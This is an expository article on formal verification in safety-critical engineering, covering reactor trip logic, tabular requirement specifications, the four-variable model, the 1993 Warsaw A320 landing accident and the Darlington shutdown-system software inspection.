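# Formal methods and formal verification in nuclear and other safety-critical engineering

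## Reactor protection software and the kinds of formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a design for one, meets a precise written specification. Computer scientists have worked on it since at least the 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra devised techniques for proving programs correct. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman et al., 2024) describes how engineers now apply it to railway signalling, aircraft, operating systems and cloud services. Some AI researchers want to extend it to AI systems. Nuclear engineers use it to check the software that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. This software is a convenient first example of what a proof can establish, because its job can be stated in one sentence and an error in it could be catastrophic.

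### The parts of a protection system

A power reactor has separate control and protection systems. The control system adjusts power, pressure and flow from minute to minute. The protection system compares measurements of the plant with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes its limit. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip.

The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes, for example, how high pressure in the cooling water triggers a reactor shutdown. Four sensors measure the pressure, each feeding a separate channel with its own cable route, equipment rack and power supply. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the signal with a limit of 2385 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The bistable puts out a steady voltage below the limit, and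 the voltage drops to zero when the limit is reached. When this happens in at least two of the four channels, voting logic cuts the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed. The breaker opens, the control rod drives lose power, and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. The voting logic is duplicated in two independent trains, each with its own breaker, and opening either breaker is enough to cut power to the drives.

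Other designs arrange their channels differently. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering (CE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes four identical channels, each with ten to sixteen measurements. The channels' contacts connect in six logic matrices, one for each pair of channels. Lawford and Wassyng (2012) report in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* that the computerised shutdown systems at Ontario's Darlington station have three channels each.

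US regulation requires much of this structure. The rules, reproduced unofficially in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, require that no single failure disable the protection function and that the system enter a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power. They also require protection to be separate from control, so that the protection system still meets all its own requirements after a fault in a control component. In the Westinghouse design, the control system uses some pressure signals from the protection channels, but receives them only through isolation amplifiers. A short circuit on the control side of an amplifier doesn't affect the protection side, and signals that pass through the amplifier never return. Separation also keeps the safety-critical program small, which makes it easier to prove properties of the program.

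### Two ways to fail

A protection system can fail by not tripping the reactor when it should, which is the dangerous failure, or by tripping it when nothing is wrong. In the NRC manual's risk estimates for two American plants, failure of the protection system contributes 6.3% to the sequences that end in core damage at Surry and 1.3% at Sequoyah. Those shares are small because the system almost always works. If it were certain to fail, the estimated risk of core damage would be 1300 times higher at Surry and 450 times higher at Sequoyah.

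A needless trip, or spurious actuation, mostly costs money. Lawford and Wassyng point out that coal or gas plants have to come on line to replace the lost power.

Measures against a missed trip tend to cause needless ones. Because the breakers need current to stay closed, a broken wire or failed power supply moves the system towards a trip. Voting makes needless trips less likely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that several sensors and channels let staff test the system while the reactor runs, and keep one faulty relay from shutting down a healthy plant. In the same Westinghouse system, emergency pumps and valves act when their relays gain power, so "power off" is not the safe state for every component.

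Voting protects against faults that strike one channel at a time, but not against a mistake that all the channels share, and identical copies of a program share every mistake. The three trip computers in each Darlington shutdown system are identical, so the station has a second shutdown system with different hardware, different programming languages and a different design team. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that plants with programmable protection systems often have a diverse back-up of this sort, though countries disagree on how to design one. The NRC's review plan for reactor trip systems (1997) requires reviewers to check, among other things, the defence against common failures in digital equipment. Yet the General Design Criteria, in the text current in August 2026, still list "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters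 that need further definition. A software error is such a failure because it is present in every channel from the start, which is why there is interest in showing that the program contains no such error.

### Specification, model and proof

To prove that the trip works, someone must first write down what "works" means. A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a notation with exact mathematical meaning. English is a poor substitute, as the NRC manual happens to illustrate. According to its summary, the bistable trips if the measurement exceeds the limit. According to its description of the component, the bistable trips when the measurement equals or exceeds the limit. At exactly 2385 psig these two sentences call for opposite actions. A formal specification has to pick one. With p₁ to p₄ for the four pressure readings, it might run:

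*trip if and only if at least two of p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ are ≥ 2385*

The phrase "two of four" needs the same care. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a common arrangement called "one out of two taken twice", which puts two sensors in trip channel A and two in trip channel B, and trips the reactor only if at least one sensor in each channel signals a trip. If both sensors in A read high while both in B read normal, plain two-out-of-four logic trips the reactor, but this arrangement does not.

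Verification also needs a model, a mathematical description of what the system does. The model may be a set of states with steps between them, a function from inputs to outputs, or a collection of logical formulas. Program text can also serve as a model if the programming language has an exact meaning. A property is a statement about the model's behaviour, such as "whenever two channels read high, the breakers open". Ter Beek and colleagues write M for the model and φ for what the system should do, and the task is to show that M satisfies φ. A proof is a chain of logical steps that establishes this for every behaviour of M.

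A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes without proving. It usually includes the tool that checked the proof, the compiler that produced the machine code, the processor, and some assumptions about the sensors. An error in any of these can make the conclusion false even if every step of the proof is sound. Lawford and Wassyng warn that a verification tool can become a single point of failure, in which case standards often require the tool to be qualified to the same level as the system. To avoid this, they do each proof with two different tools.

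### What each method establishes about the pressure trip

Testing runs the real system on chosen inputs, and for the voting logic alone it can cover every possible input. Four channels, each tripped or not, make sixteen combinations, of which eleven should trip the reactor and five should not. The solid-state version of the Westinghouse system has a built-in tester that checks all sixteen with pulses too short to move the breakers.

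Software that handles pressures as numbers has too many possible inputs to test them all. If a converter turns each sensor's signal into one of 4096 values, four sensors give about 280 trillion combinations at a single instant, which would take roughly nine years to test at a million tests a second. A program with timers or memory also depends on earlier readings, which multiplies the number again. Testers therefore run only a sample of the possible cases. Tests at 2384, 2385 and 2386 psig, for example, will expose a wrong comparison sign. But passing a sample of tests doesn't prove that the software has no faults, and the number of failure-free tests needed to support a reliability claim rises steeply as the claim gets stronger.

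**Model checking** is the automatic exploration of all reachable states of a model. Very large models exhaust the computer's memory, and many model checkers do not accept fractional numbers, so engineers simplify the model. For example, a model might record only whether each channel's pressure is high or normal, whether its sensor is working or stuck at normal, and whether the channel is in service or out for maintenance. That makes eight conditions per channel and 4,096 for four channels, which is easy to search. The engineer can then check that high pressure always trips the reactor, even with one channel out of service and one sensor stuck.

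For a design with three channels that needs two votes to trip the reactor, the tool returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps in which the property fails. A technician takes channel 1 out of service, the sensor in channel 2 sticks, and the pressure rises. Only channel 3 votes for a trip, so the reactor keeps running. With four channels, the tool verifies that the property holds in every reachable state. This is one reason to add a fourth channel. *Fault-tolerant reactor protection system* describes a design that uses two-out-of-three voting and keeps a spare channel. With three channels, the technician could instead leave channel 1 tripped during the work. This prevents the missed trip, but a single sensor that fails high will then shut the plant down unnecessarily.

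**Theorem proving** establishes a general statement by logical argument, with a program, the theorem prover, that finds or checks the steps. Let a system have *n* channels and trip on *k* votes, with *b* channels out of service and *f* sensors stuck. When the pressure reaches the limit, the other *n* − *b* − *f* channels all vote for a trip, so the reactor is sure to trip whenever

*n* − *b* − *f* ≥ *k*.

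With one channel out and one sensor stuck, two-out-of-four voting gives 2 ≥ 2, which holds, while two-out-of-three voting gives 1 ≥ 2, which does not. The same short argument covers both of the model checker's cases, along with every other number of channels and every possible pressure. A theorem prover completes some proofs by itself, but others need a skilled person to guide them. If an attempt gets stuck, it is unclear whether the statement is false or the person has just not found the proof.

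**Static analysis** examines program text without running it, usually to find general programming faults. Suppose the sensor covers 0 to 3500 psig and the program stores the pressure in tenths of a psi, in a sixteen-bit integer whose maximum is 32,767. Any pressure over 3276.7 psig will typically wrap round to a negative number, which is below the limit, so the channel will not vote for a trip. Tests near 2385 psig would all pass. An analyser based on abstract interpretation computes a safe over-estimate of all the values the program can produce, finds that the pressure value can reach 34,991, and flags the line. Because it over-estimates, it also flags some lines where nothing can go wrong, which a person has to sort out. An analyser that under-estimates gives fewer false alarms but can miss real faults, so it cannot support a claim that the program is free of them.

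**Refinement** starts from an abstract specification and replaces it step by step with more concrete ones. For example, "at least two channels at or above the limit" becomes a list of four numbers and a count, then a loop that does the counting, then program code. After each step, the engineers prove that the new version preserves the behaviour of the previous one. Railway engineers developed software for Line 14 of the Paris Metro this way, using the B method.

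| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Human work | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | A model and a property, as logical formulas | A checked proof, or an unfinished attempt | High: stating the theorem and often guiding the proof | The property holds in all cases of the model, even infinitely many |
| Model checking | A model small enough to search, and a property | Confirmation or a counterexample | Moderate: building and simplifying the model | The property holds in every reachable state of the model |
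| Static analysis | Program text | A list of possible faults, some of them false alarms | Low at first, then sorting the alarms | If the analyser over-estimates: no fault of the kinds it covers, outside the flagged lines |
| Refinement | An abstract specification | A program, with a proof for each step | High: designing and proving every step | The program preserves the behaviour of the specification |

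### Verification and validation

Everything in the table is verification, which shows that a system meets its specification. Validation separately shows that the specification is right for the plant. A proof is about a model and a specification, and either may describe the plant incorrectly.

Confusing units can make a specification wrong. The trip limit of 2385 psig is a gauge pressure, measured from atmospheric pressure, but NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* gives the system's design pressure as an absolute pressure, 2500 psia, measured from vacuum. The trip limit is about 2400 psia. If an engineer copies 2400 into the specification for a sensor that reports gauge pressure, the limit will be 15 psi too high, and every proof will still succeed. Timing is as easy to get wrong. The plant's safety analysis assumes that each channel responds within a certain time, but the specification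 given above contains no deadline, so a program that trips an hour late would satisfy it.

The model can be wrong even when the specification is right. Lawford and Wassyng trace a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin through a sensor that turns it into 3.4 volts, a converter that turns the voltage into the number 2785, and software that turns the number back into 500 kelvin, so the 0.3 is lost. With the pressure sensor imagined above, each step of the converter is worth about 0.85 psi, so if the converter rounds down, a true pressure of 2385.5 psig can become 2384.9 inside the computer, and the channel does not vote. A proof about the number in memory remains valid even though the reactor is over its limit. The Darlington engineers dealt with this by writing tolerances into their requirements where needed. The three-channel model is also incomplete, because its sensors can stick but cannot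 drift slowly or have their cables swapped.

ter Beek and colleagues call stating the property correctly a very challenging task, since so many requirements written in ordinary language are vague or incomplete. Lawford and Wassyng, who are firmly in favour of formal verification, advise against selling it as a way to reduce testing, because the proofs are about models and only the tests exercise the real equipment. Staff at Westinghouse plants test the chain from sensor to breaker in overlapping segments, so that no relay or wire falls between two tests.

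## Writing a safety requirement as a mathematical table

The two-out-of-four rule fits on one line because it depends only on the four current readings. Most real requirements have more cases, and some depend on what happened a moment earlier. Engineers in avionics and nuclear power often write these requirements as tables, known as tabular expressions. Each row gives a condition and the result that applies whenever that condition is true.

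### Where the tables came from

The notation comes from a project to rebuild the flight program of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft in the late 1970s. The new program had to behave exactly like the old one, which had about 12,000 assembler instructions. Heninger (1980), in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems*, reports that nobody had a document stating the old program's requirements. People gave different answers to the same question, and the team could settle some questions only by experimenting with the working system. The team wrote an early version of its requirements document in prose, which hid the document's gaps and inconsistencies.

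Gaps are easier to find in a table. One row in the A-7 document gives the magnetic heading output after the inertial sensors have failed. If the sensors' mode switch is at "off" or between positions, the output is 0, meaning north. Otherwise it is an angle computed from two other inputs. Exactly one of these two conditions is always true, so the row covers every case without overlap.

The tables became part of a method called Software Cost Reduction (SCR). *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports that organizations including Bell Laboratories, Lockheed and Ontario Hydro used SCR in the 1980s and 1990s, and that Ontario Hydro applied it to the Darlington shutdown systems. Lockheed's specification for the C-130J transport aircraft has more than a thousand tables.

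### Two checks on every table

Let a table have conditions c₁ to cₙ. Lawford, Froebel and Moum (2001), in *Application of Tabular Methods to the Specification and Verification*, give two properties that together guarantee exactly one result for every input:

- **Disjointness:** no two conditions are true together, so ¬(cᵢ ∧ cⱼ) whenever i ≠ j.
- **Completeness:** some condition is always true, so c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ holds for every input.

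A table with both properties is called proper. Overlap is best avoided even when the rows should give the same result, because two formulas that are equal on paper can give slightly different numbers in a computer.

Take a trip on some measurement *x* with a limit of 10.0. If the trip signal cleared as soon as *x* fell back below 10.0, a reading that hovered around the limit would switch it on and off repeatedly. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, a range in which the signal keeps its previous value. Suppose the requirement is to trip above 10.0, not to trip below 9.8, and to keep the previous value strictly between the two:

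| Condition | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| *x* > 10.0 | on |
| 9.8 < *x* < 10.0 | previous value |
| *x* < 9.8 | off |

No two rows overlap, so the table is disjoint. For completeness, a tool has to prove that

*x* > 10.0 ∨ (9.8 < *x* ∧ *x* < 10.0) ∨ *x* < 9.8

is true for every *x*. This is a proof obligation, a logical statement that someone or some tool must prove for the verification to hold. Here the proof fails. An *x* that misses the top and bottom rows must lie from 9.8 to 10.0 inclusive, and if it also misses the middle row, only the end points 9.8 and 10.0 remain.

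The SCR consistency checker reports the location of such an error in the table and displays a counterexample, a situation for which the table defines no behaviour. PVS, a theorem prover from the research institute SRI, generates the obligation automatically and stops at a formula it cannot prove, from which the engineer reads the uncovered values.

The program will still produce an output for the two values the table leaves out. Many programmers would code the table as "if the first condition holds, on; else if the second holds, previous value; else off". A reading of exactly 10.0 would then fall through to the last case and switch the trip off, even if it had been on a moment before.

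The usual repair is to change the outer rows to *x* ≥ 10.0 and *x* ≤ 9.8. Widening the middle row to 9.8 ≤ *x* ≤ 10.0 instead would also make the table proper, but then a reading that rose to exactly 10.0 and stayed there would never cause a trip. Making both changes would make the rows overlap. A checker accepts either repair on its own, so a person who knows the plant has to choose. That person must also specify the signal's value when the computer starts and there is no previous value.

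People miss these errors even when looking for them. Two independent teams had inspected the A-7 tables by hand before a tool analysed them in 1996. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that in a few minutes the tool found 17 missing cases and 57 places where the tables allowed more than one behaviour.

Failed disjointness checks can expose unwritten assumptions. Lawford and colleagues describe a developer who noticed that several functions in a reactor's trip software differed only in their constants. Each function switched a piece of trip logic on above one power level and off below another, with a deadband between them. The developer replaced these functions with a general one that took the two levels as parameters. PVS could not prove the new function's table disjoint because, if the two levels were equal, a power reading at that level would require the logic to be both on and off. The developer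 had assumed that the "on" level was always higher. Once the engineers added this assumption to the function's definition, PVS required a proof of it wherever the function was used.

### Connecting the table to the plant

In the table above, *x* could be the pressure in a pipe or a number in a computer's memory. The four-variable model, devised by David Parnas and Jan Madey, keeps the two apart. It has four kinds of quantity:

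- Monitored quantities (M) are facts about the plant, such as the true coolant pressure.
- Input quantities (I) are the values that the hardware delivers to the software, such as a converter's count.
- Output quantities (O) are the values that the software writes, such as a bit that orders a trip.
- Controlled quantities (C) are the things in the plant that the system acts on, such as the current that holds a breaker closed.

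Sensors and converters turn M into I, a mapping called IN. The software turns I into O (SOF), and the output hardware turns O into C (OUT). The requirement, REQ, goes straight from M to C and makes no mention of the computer. The design is correct if both routes lead to the same place:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

The symbol ∘ means "applied after", so IN is applied first on the right-hand side. The obligation is that REQ(*m*) = OUT(SOF(IN(*m*))) for every possible behaviour *m* of the plant.

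Heninger recalls that the A-7 team first tried to describe each output as a function of the inputs. This forced them to define intermediate values, and then more values behind those, until they were describing one particular program. They switched to describing outputs in terms of conditions in the outside world. For example, one output must change when the aircraft crosses 70° latitude, and the programmer decides how the program detects the crossing.

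A deadband also needs memory. Wassyng and Lawford (2005), in *Software tools for safety-critical software development*, handle this by treating the requirement as a machine that advances in very short clock ticks:

C(tₖ) = R(M(tₖ), S(tₖ))

S(tₖ₊₁) = NST(M(tₖ), S(tₖ))

S is the stored state, which in the example is the previous trip signal. The function R gives the result at the current tick, and NST gives the state for the next tick.

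### Why the two sides are never exactly equal

The coolant temperature from the previous section, 500.3 K in the plant but 500 K inside the software, shows the trouble with the equals sign. Suppose that the requirement is to trip above 500.2 K, and that a true temperature of 500.0 K also arrives as 500. REQ demands a trip at 500.3 K and no trip at 500.0 K. The software receives the same number both times and can give only one answer, so no program can meet the requirement. Exact equality is possible only if

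IN(*m*₁) = IN(*m*₂) implies REQ(*m*₁) = REQ(*m*₂).

In words, whenever the hardware makes two plant states look the same, the requirement must treat them the same.

PVS found this problem in a simplified pressure trip that Lawford and colleagues use as an example. The trip comes on at 2450 and clears at 2400, with a deadband between them, and the converter rounds down to a whole number. If the trip is on and the pressure falls to 2400.5, the trip is required to stay on, but the software receives 2400 and clears it. Every pressure between 2400 and 2401 gives the same mismatch.

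The engineers did not regard this as a fault, because the sensors are accurate only to ±5 units anyway. What they need is a weaker obligation with a tolerance in it. For every true pressure *m*, there must be some pressure *m*′ such that

|*m*′ − *m*| ≤ 5 and REQ(*m*′) = OUT(SOF(IN(*m*))).

At 2400.5 the choice *m*′ = 2400 satisfies this. But the tolerance also permits a late trip. If the trip is off and the pressure reaches 2454, a system that leaves it off still passes, with *m*′ = 2449. The trip limit must therefore be far enough below any pressure that could do damage. Times need tolerances as well, because the idealised requirement specifies an instant response and a real computer takes time to sample its sensors and calculate.

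### Splitting the proof into blocks

For a whole trip computer, the single equation is too large to prove in one go. The engineers first separate the code that deals with hardware from the code that makes decisions. They define Mₚ and Cₚ, the software's internal versions of the monitored and controlled quantities, and two abstraction functions, Abst_M from M to Mₚ and Abst_C from C to Cₚ. In the temperature example, Abst_M takes 500.3 to 500. The software divides into SOF_in, SOF_req and SOF_out, and three smaller obligations replace the large one:

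| Part of the system | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Input code and hardware | Abst_M = SOF_in ∘ IN |
| Decision logic | Abst_C ∘ REQ = SOF_req ∘ Abst_M |
| Output code and hardware | OUT ∘ SOF_out ∘ Abst_C = the identity on C |

Together, the three obligations imply the original equation. The full system is OUT ∘ SOF_out ∘ SOF_req ∘ SOF_in ∘ IN. SOF_in ∘ IN equals Abst_M by the input obligation, and SOF_req ∘ Abst_M equals Abst_C ∘ REQ by the decision obligation. The full system therefore equals OUT ∘ SOF_out ∘ Abst_C ∘ REQ, which equals REQ by the output obligation.

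The output obligation also prevents a verifier from choosing an Abst_C that maps "trip" and "no trip" to the same internal value. With such an Abst_C, a program that never tripped would satisfy the decision obligation.

Most of the difficulty is in the decision logic, so the engineers divide it further into blocks that follow the flow of data. One block might decide whether each sensor is past its limit, and the next whether enough sensors agree. Each block has a small equation relating part of the requirement to part of the design. This requires the verifier to specify how the intermediate values in the requirement correspond to those in the design.

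This only works if the requirement and the design divide the job in the same way, and designers often have good reasons to divide it differently. For those cases, Wassyng and Lawford describe adding a set of tables that has the behaviour of the requirement but the structure of the design. The engineers prove that the design matches the extra tables, and then that the extra tables behave the same as the original ones wherever their structures differ.

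### A requirement that was met and wrong

Neither the table checks nor these proofs can show that REQ itself is right. In a landing accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, the aircraft's logic worked as designed, but the design did not fit the situation. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a wet runway, hit an embankment and caught fire, killing two people.

After touchdown, an A320 slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust, and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers and reverse thrust can be disastrous in the air, so the aircraft's logic keeps them locked until it detects a landing. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions. Once selected, the spoilers extend if the shock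 absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or if the wheels on both gears are turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. Reverse thrust requires both shock absorbers to be compressed. Each shock absorber needs a load of at least 6300 kg to compress.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and came in fast with a strong tailwind. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, with the aircraft banked against the crosswind. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. Only 1275 metres of runway remained, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

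The spoiler rule would pass both checks if written as a table, because its conditions are either met or not met and each case has one result. A proof that the software implemented the rule would also have succeeded. But the rule only approximated "the aircraft is on the runway", and on that landing the aircraft was on the runway before the rule's conditions were met. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that when the nose wheel touched down, at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, so even a level landing would have left the braking locked out for about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition didn't help, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water and never spun up.

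The braking logic was only one of several factors in the accident. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw put the crew's decisions first and listed the design, along with inadequate information in the operating manual, as something that affected their actions. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed 3160 metres to stop, on a runway of about 2800. If the logic had required only one main gear and the nose gear to be down, as on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped in 2745 metres. It would also have stopped in time at the speeds that Lufthansa's manual allowed, or with tyres that gripped. He concluded that it was not worthwhile to single out one cause. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

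The designers had to reconcile two requirements, as with a reactor trip. The spoilers must never deploy in the air and must deploy promptly on the ground. Being "on the ground" is a physical fact that sensors can approximate, unlike "harm" in proposals to prove AI systems safe.

### How engineers look for wrong requirements

Engineers have no proof method for this problem, but they have ways of finding mistakes. Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes. Lawford and Wassyng report that Darlington required this analysis, with particular attention to single failures that could defeat the system, and that the written requirements had to address each hazard found. The A-7 team used a checklist of undesired events, such as a temporary sensor failure or a pilot entering a wrong value, and asked pilots and maintenance programmers what the system should do in each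 case.

A second approach is to animate the specification, which means running it like a program before any program exists. Heitmeyer and colleagues did this for a car's cruise control, feeding a simulator a ten-step sequence of events. The simulator reported that the car had gained speed at step six faster than their assumptions about real cars allowed, and that a property they expected to hold had failed at step nine. The property still failed after they corrected the acceleration, so either the specification or the expected property was wrong, and a person had to decide which. Animating the A320 rule with a fast touchdown on one wheel and a flooded runway would have shown the spoilers staying down, but only if someone had thought to try that combination.

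Experts in the plant or the aircraft must be able to read the specification, because they are most likely to think of something it omits. At Darlington, the tables used ordinary phrases for complicated conditions, each with a mathematical definition elsewhere in the document. Lawford and Wassyng rank readability for such experts as the first thing to look for in a formal method. When Heninger's team met the engineers and programmers who maintained the A-7 program, these experts rejected all but four of a long list of assumptions that the team had believed would always hold.

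## Darlington: proof after the code was written, then a redesign

At Darlington, engineers first wrote such tables for existing software, because the regulator did not trust the software enough to license the station. They later rewrote the software with the proofs in mind. The two projects are useful to compare because the same organisations did much the same job twice.

Darlington has four reactors, each with two independent protection systems, called shutdown systems there (SDS1 and SDS2). SDS1 drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. SDS2 injects gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water that slows the neutrons. These shutdown systems were the first in Canada in which software alone determined when to trip.

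Much of what follows comes from *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993). The survey team interviewed people on every side of the dispute in June 1992. The regulator paid for part of the survey, and the participants reviewed drafts of it.

### A dispute over finished software

The utility, Ontario Hydro, and the state-owned reactor designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), expected software to save about C$1 million and to be easier to change late in the project. In June 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), had no objection in principle but asked them to keep the system as simple as earlier designs.

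An audit in September 1985 found that the developers were not always following their own development plan, and the AECB then complained that they had begun coding before issuing the specification. By the end of 1986, AECB staff were convinced there was a serious problem but could not say exactly what it was. In March 1987 they found discrepancies between the documents and could not tell whether the software met its requirements.

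Asmis, the AECB director responsible for accepting such software, explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* why good test results were not enough. If a containment building survives a pressure test at 1.15 times its design load, engineers can expect it to hold at every lower pressure. But a program can pass two tests with nearly equal inputs and still fail on an input between them. The AECB also had no way to measure how reliable a program was. It already expected mathematical analysis of accidents such as a burst pipe, so it decided to expect mathematical inspection of the software too.

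In mid-1987 the AECB hired David Parnas, co-author of the four-variable model. He concluded that nobody could properly review the software, because the documents were too poor to show whether the program was correct. He recommended new documents, testing with random inputs, and restructuring the code around information hiding, his own design principle. In this approach, each part of a program, called a module, contains one design decision that the other modules don't depend on, so changing it later affects only that module.

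Ontario Hydro and AECL refused to restructure the program. They had modelled it on the hardware shutdown system at the Bruce station, which they considered sound evolutionary engineering. The code had a good history, no safety problem had emerged, and they thought a rewrite might introduce new errors. Software experts in four other countries told the AECB there might be a serious problem, and in November 1988 the utility's own internal review concluded that the software did not meet its original design standards. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher hired by the utility, took a middle position. She thought the code was reviewable and did not object to imitating the hardware, but the AECB described her findings on SDS1 as basically similar to its own.

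By January 1989, large changes to the code would have caused a long delay, so Parnas proposed leaving the code as it was and inspecting it mathematically. If the inspection showed that the code matched its specification and did nothing extra, the AECB would stop treating the software as an obstacle to the licence.

Kelly, a retired member of the verification team, recalls in his slides *Parnas Tables* that the utility agreed "reluctantly". It had borrowed billions of dollars to build the station, and he puts the interest at about $1.8 million a day for all four reactors.

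### How the inspection worked

Each of the three main steps had its own team.

The first team, led by Dominic Chan of AECL, turned the informal requirements into tables. It had at most three members and little guidance besides some pages of the A-7 specification that an AECB official had sent as a model.

The second team, led by Rick Hohendorf of Ontario Hydro, worked from the code. For each routine, the team wrote a program function table, which gives the routine's results directly in terms of its inputs. The computer scientist Harlan Mills had proposed a similar way of describing programs. Any piece of code that finishes running turns a starting state into a final state, so it defines a mathematical function, however many steps it takes.

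Take a routine for the trip with a deadband from the previous section. It uses a working variable, *d*:

```
d := x - 10.0
if d >= 0 then trip := on
else if d <= -0.2 then trip := off
```

If we treat the arithmetic as exact, its program function table is:

| Condition | Trip signal afterwards |
|---|---|
| *x* ≥ 10.0 | on |
| 9.8 < *x* < 10.0 | no change |
| *x* ≤ 9.8 | off |

The table omits the working variable and includes a row for the deadband, which the code handles without a dedicated line. A verifier can compare this table with the requirement row by row. If the programmer had typed > instead of >= in the second line of the code, the top row would begin at *x* > 10.0, and the comparison would show a difference at exactly 10.0.

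Real routines were much harder. Kelly shows one from SDS1 that averages the readings of twelve neutron detectors in groups of three. It has 433 lines, of which only 34 are executable, and he estimates that its tables would fill about 21 pages. The routine handles one detector each time it runs, skips readings outside set limits, and calculates the averages on later runs. A verifier therefore has to follow values from one run to the next. The routine also checks that the program is calling its parts in the right order, which adds cases.

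The third team, led by Glenn Archinoff of Ontario Hydro, compared the two sets of tables. It matched each variable in the requirements with one in the program and then worked through the modules. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum stress in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011) that this team was independent of the people who had derived the tables from the code. When two tables differed mathematically, the analysts had to work out whether the program would also behave differently. Ontario Hydro's safety division ruled on the discrepancies, and the programmers changed the code only if there was a safety concern.

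Finally, the teams presented their results to the AECB in meetings chaired by an independent consultant. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the material for the AECB, needed one to two months to learn the notation. He checked the proofs and ended up writing many of his own. If his result differed from Ontario Hydro's, he asked why.

The verifiers did all of this by hand, without a theorem prover, and laid out the tables in Microsoft Excel. The programmers were still revising the software, so the second team started from one version and then had to update its tables for the next. Completion was always "two weeks away". Parnas had written that inspectors need quiet time to think, but Kelly remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

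The inspection of SDS1 began in August 1989, and in November the AECB allowed the first reactor to run at 1% power. It licensed full power in February 1990, after the inspection of SDS2.

### What it cost

Craigen and colleagues put the software at about 20,000 lines of high-level code, 7,000 in SDS1 and 13,000 in SDS2, with another 6,000 lines of assembler across the two. These counts are unreliable. When they asked for a breakdown of SDS1, they were told it had about 2,500 executable lines and nearly 20,000 lines of comments. The part that needed proof was therefore quite small, but the specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each system.

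The inspection took an estimated 35 person-years, with up to 25 or 30 people working on it at once. The shutdown computers cost about C$16 million including hardware, and verification accounted for 25% of that, or C$4 million. Kelly gives a much higher figure of over $18 million. His rough calculation seems to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The lower figure seems more reliable, because 60 people is about twice the largest team reported in the survey and Kelly's slides date from at least a decade later.

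According to Craigen and colleagues, problems with the shutdown system delayed the licence by at least two to three months and perhaps by as much as a year, and each month cost C$20 million in interest. Even the shorter delay would have cost C$40–60 million, ten to fifteen times as much as the verification labour.

Formal methods do not deserve all the blame for this. The AECB had rejected the earlier evidence, and going back to hardware would have meant waiting a year for parts, so the inspection may have been the fastest way left to get a licence. Parnas also pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had delayed the station. The survey reaches no conclusion on whether the inspection slowed the licence down or made it possible.

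### What it found

The participants never agreed on whether the inspection had made the reactors safer.

Parnas said that the verification had found a major error, since corrected, which earlier tests and reviews had missed. He traced the error to an ambiguity in the documentation. Ontario Hydro and AECL said that no safety-related problem had been found and that they had needed formal methods only to get the licence. Chan thought that writing the requirements formally was worthwhile because it made them clearer, but that the proofs had done little except convince the AECB. Hohendorf found deriving the tables useful because it exposed needless complexity and some timing problems. It also made someone outside the development group examine the code closely, which in his experience had never happened before.

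Some of the disagreement arises because people had different versions of the software in mind. Craigen and colleagues report that an earlier version contained safety-related discrepancies, but that the version the AECB licensed had no known ones. They conclude that the inspection led to a few safety-related changes in the code, which mildly contradicts the utility's account. All the main witnesses also had a stake in the answer. Parnas had designed the inspection, and the utility had spent years defending the code.

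The code also underwent fault tree analysis, a form of hazard analysis, on Leveson's recommendation. The analysis found no error that could create a hazard, but it prompted 42 changes to the code, and Leveson reported that the utility considered the system safer as a result.

Kelly, the harshest critic, says the exercise cost upwards of $30 million, more than his own estimate for the verification alone, "with no increase in safety". The survey's evidence of corrected discrepancies counts against that judgement. He has a stronger complaint, that the proofs left out the compiler, the timing, the computer arithmetic and the kernel (the small program that runs the others). All of these belong to the trusted base.

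### A licence with a condition

In its licence letter of 23 February 1990, the AECB called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term". It told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software, and to agree on a proper standard before starting. Kelly considered this a poor reward for having just proved the software correct.

The reason was maintenance. A proof covers one version of a program, so if an engineer changes a line, someone has to show that every proof that depends on that line still holds. In the original software, it was hard to tell which proofs those were. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the AECB might have had to repeat the whole inspection and the testing to judge whether a change was safe. The first licence therefore allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, even though Ontario Hydro had chosen software partly because it was easy to change.

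### Designing the software for proof

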